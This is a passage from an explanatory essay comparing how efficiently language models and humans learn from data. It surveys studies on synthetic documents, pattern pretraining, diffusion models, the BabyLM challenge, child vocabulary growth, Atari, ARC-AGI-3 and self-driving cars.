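P(d₂ | d₁) = sum over c of P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁).

To write a good second document, the model has to infer the concept behind the first. Predicting one document at a time never directly requires this.

The model had 3 billion parameters. In the smaller experiment, it was trained on 200 billion tokens, with only 10 billion distinct tokens of real text available. The baseline repeated the real text 20 times. The new method repeated it 12.5 times and used invented text for the remaining 75 billion tokens. This raised average accuracy on six sets of questions from 47.7% to 50.0%. A model trained on 200 billion distinct tokens of real text reached 53.2%, so the invented text gave 42% of the gain from having twenty times as much real text.

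In the larger experiment, with 50 billion distinct tokens and a trillion in all, the invented documents raised accuracy from 55.4% to 56.2%. That was 48% of the benefit of more real text, but the result was less steady than this percentage makes it look. The comparison model, with 482 billion distinct tokens, about ten times as many as the baseline, gained only 1.7 points. On one collection of ordinary web text, the invented documents gave about half of the possible improvement in the smaller experiment but only a sixth in the larger one.

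The invented documents are also less reliable than the originals. One real page about San Diego coffeehouses describes Café Lestat as having good beans but average baristas, while a document generated from it describes the café as a stand-out with amazing baristas. Yang and colleagues found factual errors in 15.1% of the invented documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of the real ones. A model can still learn how people write about coffee from such a document, but it gains no knowledge of San Diego.

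Yang and colleagues matched the two methods by the number of tokens in the final training run. That count leaves out the computation used to train the writing model and generate tens of billions of tokens. Outside knowledge may also enter, because the search for similar documents uses a program that turns each document into a list of numbers. Such programs generally learn from other large text collections, and even a list showing only which documents are similar contains information about their meaning.

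The team avoided using a strong existing model, the more obvious source of outside knowledge, to write or rewrite the training text. They cite work in which text from such a teacher was up to seven times as effective as real text. That gain may be useful to a developer who already has the teacher, but it does not measure how much a learner can get from a fixed text.

### Practice on patterns without words

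A learner with a better prior needs less data, so some researchers have tried to give models a useful prior before training them on language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) did this by training models on moving patterns in a 12 by 12 grid. Each cell has one of ten states, and a small neural network with random parameters determines how it changes in response to its neighbours. Every sequence uses a new network, so the model has to infer the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. It will later need the same kind of inference to use the context of a passage. The team discarded patterns that the compression program gzip could shrink by half or more as too simple.

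Lee and colleagues trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of these patterns, then on ordinary text. They report the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 98 billion tokens of text, had 6% lower perplexity than it did without the patterns, or about 0.09 bits less loss per token. It also reached the final loss of the model trained without patterns using 1.6 times fewer tokens, counting the pattern tokens. Surprisingly, training first on the patterns helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

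In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) traced much of this to the baseline. They repeated one of the experiments with 400 million parameters and about 9 billion tokens of text and found a gain of 5.4%. When they reduced the spread of the random numbers used to initialize part of the model from 1 to 0.02, the ordinary model's perplexity fell by 9.0% and the advantage of the patterns disappeared. They also found that restarting a component of the training program between phases, as earlier studies had done, put an opening phase of real text at a disadvantage. That may help explain the odd result.

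The 9% improvement is itself evidence that standard training left information in the data unused. Changing the starting spread reduced the surprise of each token by about 0.14 bits with no extra data or computation. The original experiment had found a real shortfall in standard training, but removing it did not require the patterns.

With a well-chosen starting spread, Stern and colleagues still found that the patterns helped a model of 336 million parameters when it had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, provided that the patterns were added to the usual training. The gain disappeared by a billion tokens. When the patterns had to share a fixed computing budget with the text, they never helped, and repeated passes over 100 million tokens of text did better than every artificial alternative. A longer test with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens also showed no benefit.

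One reason may be that the models forget the patterns. In a further test, a model began to get worse at predicting them as soon as its training switched to ordinary text. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this but did not clearly improve the model's predictions of language. Stern and colleagues' models all had fewer than a billion parameters, whereas Lee and colleagues found larger gains at 3 billion than at 1.6 billion. Nobody has yet run the larger experiment with the improved starting values.

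### Filling in gaps

A standard language model always predicts a token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model predicts randomly hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. A passage of L tokens has only L prefixes to predict from but 2^L possible ways to hide tokens, so each new pass over the text gives the model a different prediction task.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained diffusion models and standard language models with one billion parameters each. Every model processed 96 billion tokens, but the number of distinct tokens varied. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens, repeated 192 times, performed about as well as a standard model trained on 1.5 billion distinct tokens. The team also trained one model of each kind, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code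 for about 150 passes, and the diffusion model overtook the standard one on programming tests. When distinct text was plentiful, the standard model learned faster and performed better.

Diffusion models need more computation to get these results, both in training and in use. It is also unclear whether the saving comes from diffusion itself. Ni and colleagues found that adding random noise to the standard model's input and parameters helped but did not close the gap. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) instead attributes most of the saving to the hiding of tokens, which can be imitated in standard models by randomly dropping tokens from their input. With token dropping and weight decay, standard models did as well as diffusion models or better. The findings may differ because of how well each team tuned its standard model, and Kim and colleagues' results on weight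 decay show how much tuning can matter.

### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge is an annual contest to train models on about as much language as a child encounters. It aims to close the gap in data efficiency between people and machines, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). The contest's standard tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words. Entrants may make ten passes over the text and use unlimited computation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

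In 2025, the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a model trained to fill in hidden tokens, with the choice of which tokens to hide changing during training. Other strong entries combined this gap-filling with next-token prediction. The contest allows at most ten passes over the text, which favours methods that learn more from each pass over those that repeat the text hundreds of times.

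The 2026 entry *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* let the model learn how to divide words into tokens instead of fixing the division in advance. In the 100-million-word track, its gap-filling version averaged 53.7% on six tests, compared with 49.4% for the same design with fixed tokens and 50.6% for the organisers' baseline. Random guessing would score 42.9%, so learned tokens raised the margin over chance from 6.5 points to 10.8. In a next-token model, the same change raised the average only from 50.6% to 50.8%.

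Turning these scores into a factor of data efficiency would require knowing how fast each baseline improves with more text. The scores also cover very different skills. The best version chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but scored 22% on keeping track of objects in a story, where guessing would give 20%. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) concluded from the first round of the contest that models can learn robust generalizations about language from 100 million words, though not yet by mechanisms that people plausibly use.

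### Whether the gains add up

Multiplying the factors from different studies would greatly exaggerate the total saving in data. Some methods do combine. In Kim and colleagues' estimates, tuned weight decay more than doubled data efficiency, and ensembles more than doubled it again. Mandal and colleagues' improved ensembles raised the factor for plain ensembles by about a fifth. Other methods seem to draw on the same unused information, since weight decay and randomly dropped tokens gave standard models the advantage that diffusion models had shown.

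The gain that Yang and colleagues got from invented documents may also overlap with the gain from weight decay. They trained their baseline on the same text 20 times with one fixed set of training settings. Kim and colleagues found that with this much repetition, a model needs far more weight decay than usual, at least when the model is large for the amount of text. A better-tuned baseline might have kept improving for longer, leaving less for the invented documents to add.

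Tuning also brings in a little information from outside the training text, because researchers choose settings by how well the model predicts other text. Picking one of sixteen values for weight decay adds at most four bits. But a few bits can matter a great deal, as they did when Stern and colleagues changed a single starting value. They also had a language model propose many of their settings, so information from that model's own training data may have influenced the experiments on 100 million tokens.

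## Comparisons with human learners

The BabyLM contest's limit of 100 million words comes from estimates of how much language a child encounters. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million. These figures are based on whole-day recordings from 329 families around Denver, whose children wore recorders in their clothing. Software counted an average of about 12,700 adult words in twelve hours, or 4.6 million a year, with large differences between families. The count left out television and the speech of other children. No child recorded was older than four, so the figure for a 12-year-old is an extrapolation.

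Other estimates are of the same order. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives 30 to 40 million words as a rough upper limit by the age of three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives 50 to 200 million words by the age of 13, or 65 to 260 million tokens at 1.3 tokens per word. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million words by college age. Patel's essay on sample efficiency, also titled *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes 2,000 words an hour and arrives at about 200 million tokens by adulthood. That hourly rate is about twice what the recorders picked up, but people also take in words by reading.

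Patel compares his figure of 200 million tokens for a person with training sets of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference "close to a million fold". Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times his figure for a person, a hundred trillion is 500,000 times, and a million-fold difference would require 200 trillion. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Those are 75,000 and 200,000 times Patel's figure.

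The ratio also doesn't account for differences in what people and models learn. A large model learns dozens of languages, along with computer programming, medicine and law, which is more than any person learns. It is more informative to compare how much data each needs to reach the same level of ability.

### Learning the same things

Researchers can test grammar even in small models. In the BLiMP test, a model sees pairs of nearly identical sentences and should give the grammatical one a higher probability. The 410-million-parameter model in *Reading Without a Reader* was right 80.5% of the time after training on about 300 billion tokens, or 230 billion words. GPT-BERT, a BabyLM entry, reached 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). GPT-BERT therefore got about the same score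 with roughly 1/23,000 as much distinct text. This suggests that most of the text in a large training set isn't needed to learn grammar, although the two projects may not have used identical versions of the test.

Children still seem to do better with the same number of words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* cites evidence that children process syntax like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. (The Denver recordings would suggest 10 to 35 million.) Models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach human performance on any of the syntax tests it reviews. Some fail at forming questions in much the same way after 50 million words as after 10 million. The difference in data efficiency can't be expressed as a factor while the models score below humans, but the gap is much narrower than a ratio of 75,000 suggests.

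Small models fall further behind on meaning than on grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more of this text, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but on meaning and knowledge of the world they improved less than models trained on artificial text. A child who hears "put it back in there" can see what "it" is and where "there" is, but the transcript contains only the words.

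The size of the gap also depends on the learner's age. Frank fitted a model to parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power κ. If a child collected evidence at a steady rate, κ would be 1. The fitted values ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a one-year-old has one chance in a thousand of saying a certain word. By the second birthday, that chance would only double if κ were 1, but with κ at 10.6 the odds rise about 1,500-fold, to a chance of about 60%.

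Language models did not speed up in this way. Frank trained small models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their values of κ were close to 1. He notes that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. A single figure for how much more efficiently people learn words than models do would therefore be misleading. Children may speed up partly because their brains are growing and partly because they can use familiar words to work out new ones. Frank's data do not separate these causes, and because they record what children say, they also reflect improvement in speaking.

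### How much a person stores

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate that an adult English speaker stores only about 12.5 million bits of information about the language. They assume 40,000 words and idioms, and represent each meaning as a region in a 300-dimensional space. Locating a meaning takes one bit per dimension, so the meanings take 12 million bits in all. The sounds of the words take another 400,000 bits, rough word frequencies take 80,000, and syntax takes only about 700. Their estimates for the total range from 0.8 million to 40.8 million bits. The central estimate averages about 1,900 bits a day over 18 years.

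Dividing 12.5 million bits by Patel's 200 million tokens gives 0.06 bits per token. The area under Chinchilla's loss curve gave 0.06 to 0.09 bits per token for a language model. By this crude measure, a person does not take in more information per token than a model, and models see more text than people partly because they learn much more.

The match is partly luck, since the two measures are not the same. The human figure covers only knowledge of the language, not the other things people learn through words, such as recipes and history, while the model's figure includes some waste. Thomas Landauer estimated that human memory holds about a billion bits, which would be five bits per token if all of it arrived in words. Most of it presumably doesn't, so if both estimates are roughly right, the true figure for a person is between 0.06 and 5 bits per token. That range is too wide to show how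 much of the human advantage comes from extracting more from each word and how much from having less to learn.

### What the senses add

Word counts leave out a great deal of the data a child receives. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second. That makes about 1.15 million gigabytes of visual data, 57 times as much as a text collection of ten trillion tokens at two bytes each.

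*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects several of these numbers. Measurements on the eyes of guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, not 10 bytes. The two eyes also see largely the same scene, so together they supply perhaps 1.2 times as much information as one. Over about 200 million waking seconds, a 12-year-old then receives

1 million fibres × 10 bits × 1.2 × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

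A current text collection of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, at four bits per token. The visual data contain about 15 times as much.

The ratio of fifteen probably overstates how much a child could learn from vision. The optic nerve compresses the image somewhat, but most of what someone sees at one moment is still predictable from the moment before, as titotal observed about the frames of a falling apple. If 95% of the bits were redundant for this reason, the text would contain more information than the visual data. Much of the remaining information may be random detail, as nearly all of it is in Finzi and colleagues' images.

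Patel replies that blind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, makes the same argument about people who are both deaf and blind. He thinks more than 99% of sensory data is visual, though he has not checked the figure. If so, by age 12 a child born blind has received less than a sixth as much sensory information as the 40 trillion tokens contain, and still grows up to reason and speak as well as anyone.

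This is good evidence that the volume of visual data does not explain human learning, but it doesn't show that experience without words is unimportant. Even one per cent of 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits is tens of thousands of times the information in the words a child hears, and a blind child can learn about objects, space and other people by touching, moving and listening. The 99% figure is also in dispute. The essay's guess is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position could together add about as much information as vision, in which case a blind child would lose only about half.

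Byrnes adds that a fair count would include the pictures and video on which developers train current models, and not only their text.

### What evolution could supply

Many people object that evolution has already trained the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model starts from random numbers. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but the correct figure is about 0.75 gigabytes, because the genome has about 3 billion base pairs and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to store. A model with 5 trillion parameters, his estimate for a leading one, takes up several thousand gigabytes.

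The correction strengthens his argument, but the size of a model's file exaggerates the difference. By the estimate from its loss curve, Chinchilla learned only about 11 to 16 gigabytes of structure, or 15 to 22 times what the genome can hold. The knowledge of English that Mollica and Piantadosi counted would fit into the genome about 480 times. The genome's capacity alone therefore does not rule out a large amount of inherited knowledge. But much of what people know, such as the English word for a fork, can't be in the genome because evolution had no access to it.

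The genome holds less than a gigabyte, but that is plenty to specify a learning method and a good starting point. The program that trains a language model is far smaller, and Stern and colleagues' experiments showed that a single starting value can matter a lot. The genome could determine how regions of the brain connect, how connections change with experience, and which things a child finds rewarding or painful. Patel thinks the genome is most like the settings and the loss that an engineer chooses before training, and mentions the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone's view that the loss was the more important product of evolution of the two.

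Curiosity is one such drive. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, points are so rare that a program acting at random almost never scores and has nothing to learn from. Agent57, a program that also rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on that game and the 56 others in the set. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that simple drives like this will be easy to reinvent, but that recreating more specialised ones, such as those behind social life, will take a lot of computation.

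Patel also argues that evolution cannot explain why models need so much data for each additional skill after pretraining. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, whereas developers pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and then have the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. The essay answers that a pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. Both descriptions seem accurate. The model learns quickly from its prompt but slowly through updates to its parameters. It loses what it learned from the prompt when the conversation ends, while a person who reads the same documentation remembers some of it.

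### Whether a bigger network would be enough

The human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each synapse counts as one parameter, Patel's figures make the brain about 20 times the size of a leading model. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the ratio at 15, comparing 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Larger networks need less data, so size could explain some of the human advantage.

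With the corrected Chinchilla constants, however, making a model 15 times larger than the best size for its computing budget reduces the text it needs by a factor of only about 4, and even an infinitely large model would reduce it by only about 7. Patel uses a factor of about 10 and concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether". That follows if word counts are the right comparison, but not for grammar, where reducing the text by a factor of a few might close much of the gap between models and people.

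Nobody knows whether a synapse should count as one parameter. One group of researchers needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single nerve cell, which suggests that a synapse may count as many more than one. Byrnes has compared such findings to the physics of a transistor, which takes 22 parameters to model accurately but only has to be on or off in a computer.

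Size could also matter more if the network learned by a different method. The essay points out that the amount of experience was fixed and evolution could add synapses more easily than years of life, so selection would tend to favour a method suited to very large networks and very little data. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen suggests such a method, which is to train extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets while making much larger parameter updates than usual at each step. He expects such a network to perform poorly until late in training and to memorise little.

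Kim and colleagues' results partly support this, since their large networks needed far more weight decay than usual when text was scarce. But their extrapolated data saving is only about 5 times, which is small compared with the ratios between models' and people's word counts. That saving is for 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a lifetime.

Byrnes does not believe that the brain is an enormous language model, though he accepts that the story "hangs together". He argues that the cortex is structured nothing like the layers of a transformer, and that people can keep learning throughout their lives.

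### What a player already knows

People rarely start a new task without relevant prior knowledge. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters, using a simple video game with platforms, ladders and monsters. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes how they removed one familiar cue at a time. They drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, added decoy blocks, covered the background with textures that hid which surfaces could bear the player's weight, made similar things look different, and turned the game on its side. Several of these changes slowed players considerably. When the researchers masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves.

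The researchers also tested a learning program on a smaller version of the game. Removing the meaning of objects, or the cues about what they were for, made almost no difference to the program, because it had never used that information. It did slow down when similar things no longer looked alike.

The experiment shows that knowledge from outside the game made people at least ten times faster at it. That factor measures time, not information, and applies to one game. The players also kept a great deal of knowledge that no change to the picture could remove, such as the expectation that objects persist and that actions have effects. With no prior knowledge at all, they would presumably have been much slower still.

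Mollica and Piantadosi's arithmetic gives a similar result for words. If a child has to build each meaning from nothing, 40,000 meanings take 12 million bits, or 300 bits per word. If the child already has the 40,000 concepts and only needs to learn which word goes with which, there are 40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 × ... × 1 possible pairings, and identifying the right one takes about 554,000 bits, or about 14 bits per word. A child who knows what horses and stripes are can learn "zebra" from one clear example, but learning about horses and stripes also took data.

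An engineer can supply such knowledge too. One participant in the discussion of the essay cited a program with built-in general ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals, which learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people need. This suggests that much of the fast learning in these games comes from the prior. Byrnes's camp can fairly reply that nobody has shown how a network would acquire an equally useful prior from a child's experience.

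Children also choose some of their data. A toddler points at things, asks what they are and gets corrected. The recorded two-year-olds in Denver took about 550 conversational turns a day with adults. A model in pretraining can't ask questions. Nobody has measured how much of the human advantage comes from choosing data.

### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a more even test, because a program and a person can play for the same length of time. EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, starts with a random network and learns to predict what will happen in the game. It uses these predictions to plan its moves, and reanalyses its old experience as they improve. After 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 Atari games was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score.

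*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that the program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, with large differences in both directions.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |

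The program does well in games that award points often for quick reactions, but fails in games where a player has to explore a large space or carry out a long plan before scoring. In *Private Eye*, the player is a detective who collects clues around a city. Someone who has heard of detectives can guess what to do, but a program given only pixels and points has to find its first reward by chance. In nine of the games, including the last three in the table, people still beat every neural-network program in the comparison.

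These results show that neural networks do not always need vastly more play than people. They do not show whether the same approach would work outside small, closed worlds. The two-hour limit also excludes the extensive practice the program does inside its own predictions.

### Puzzles that are new to the player

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well a learner can handle new tasks. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games. People can solve all of these games, even though they get no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal.

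Scores rose very quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score of a leading model was 0.50%, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The foundation's results page *Claude Opus 5* reports that this model scored 30.16% in July, and 97.5% on the original grids. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also by the foundation, reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

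The foundation uses 62.7% for comparisons with other models. The model's parameters were the same in both September tests, but it scored higher with better management of its notes and past moves, which let it use what it had already observed. Much of the remaining shortfall therefore lay in keeping track of evidence during a game.

A high score shows that a model can learn a new game from its own play during the test, but not how much data it needed beforehand to become able to do so. Practice on similar games improves a model's prior, so it needs less evidence per game even if its method of learning has not changed. For example, if practice has shown that only a thousand of a million possible rules come up, finding the right one takes about 10 bits of evidence instead of 20.

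Patel suspects that much recent progress in AI is of this kind, and that developers have widened the range of tasks in the training data more than they have improved how efficiently models learn from it. As evidence he cites an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He argues that competitors can copy data by questioning a rival's model but can't copy its training methods that way. This evidence is suggestive at best, because methods also spread through publications and people who change jobs. People who take the ARC tests have also had years of practice, with toys, video games and other puzzles, and the coloured grids suit human vision.

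### Learning to drive

The best-known comparison is between self-driving cars and a teenager, who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its self-driving software switched on. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's distance would take 6.7 million hours, or 330,000 times as long as the teenager's practice, and Tesla's would take 330 million hours, or 17 million times as long.

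Patel accepts that a teenager also brings 16 years of experience with the physical world, but says that the companies have still needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. A person is awake for about 93,000 hours in 16 years. Tesla's total driving time is about 3,600 times that, which fits his range, while Waymo's is only about 70 times. Miles on the road are a poor measure of training data, because the companies may not train on all of them and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

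*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes much of the difference to the limited memory of the car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses, and a smaller network needs more data to reach the same performance.

Byrnes agrees that comparing a teenager's practice with Waymo's data is unfair. He proposes instead giving any known general learning method the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours in a car. He is confident that no existing method would then drive like a person, because this approach would have been much easier for companies than what they did.

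The essay's author replied that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer and about two years of varied driving experience, could plausibly learn to drive as well as a person. He put the chance at 60% but conceded that some ideas for training such a system are missing. Nobody has tried it, and two years of driving is still far more than 30 hours.

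### Facts and definitions

The three writers agree more than their conclusions suggest, since all of them think that current language models learn less efficiently than people in some important respect. Patel estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient. Byrnes agrees that people are far ahead in the sense that matters to him, and he expects someone to discover a quite different learning method that plans with a learned model of the world. The essay's author thinks that unequal comparisons account for most of the gap and that familiar methods, such as learned world models, replay and artificial data, can close most of the rest.

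Experiments could settle some of their disagreements. One is whether existing methods would learn what a person learns if given that person's experience and a much larger network. Another is how much computation a better method would take. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train an AI with human abilities, though he bases this mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does. The author expects training to take at least a thousand times as much, because nearly every known way to learn from less data uses more computation.

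Other disagreements are about whether to count simulated experience. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. Suppose it had learned the rules from 100 games on a real board and played the rest in its own simulation. An engineer with few real games available would count only the 100. Byrnes, whose argument about replayed memories was described earlier, would still consider the 40 million essential to understanding how AlphaZero learns. Another participant asked whether the brain might run vast numbers of fast, unconscious simulations, in which case people would also learn from far more experience than they get in the real world. Byrnes finds that implausible, but neither side offered a measurement.

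The choice of unit matters just as much. Patel converts all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood into tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A hundred billion tokens would be about 260 for every waking second. At four bits per token, the essay's estimate of 12 million bits a second for the eyes would be 3 million tokens a second. A person's total experience is still hundreds of times smaller than a model's training text by Patel's count, but larger by the essay's. Both counts are valid, because a program can summarise a picture in a few hundred tokens or record it in millions.

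A person is a physical system that learns to speak, reason and drive from one lifetime of experience, however that experience is counted. Evolution's contribution through the genes takes up less than a gigabyte, so a child's experience is enough for a learner with a starting point of that size and a feasible method of learning. This is especially clear for grammar. A blind child becomes fluent after tens of millions of words, without most of the sensory data that sighted children receive, while models trained on 100 million words still fall short on some tests. This is strong evidence that better learners than current models are possible, although it does not show that they would need little computation on the computers we have.

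Human learning is weak evidence of how little data a learner could need. By Mollica and Piantadosi's central estimate, an English speaker has learned 12.5 million bits about the language. If every token supplied three bits, all of them useful, about 4 million tokens would be enough. By Patel's count, a person encounters 50 times as many. No real learner could use every bit, but humans were not under evolutionary pressure to come as close as possible. Children had to learn to talk within a few years, with a brain that their bodies could feed, and learning from a tenth as many words would have brought no further advantage.
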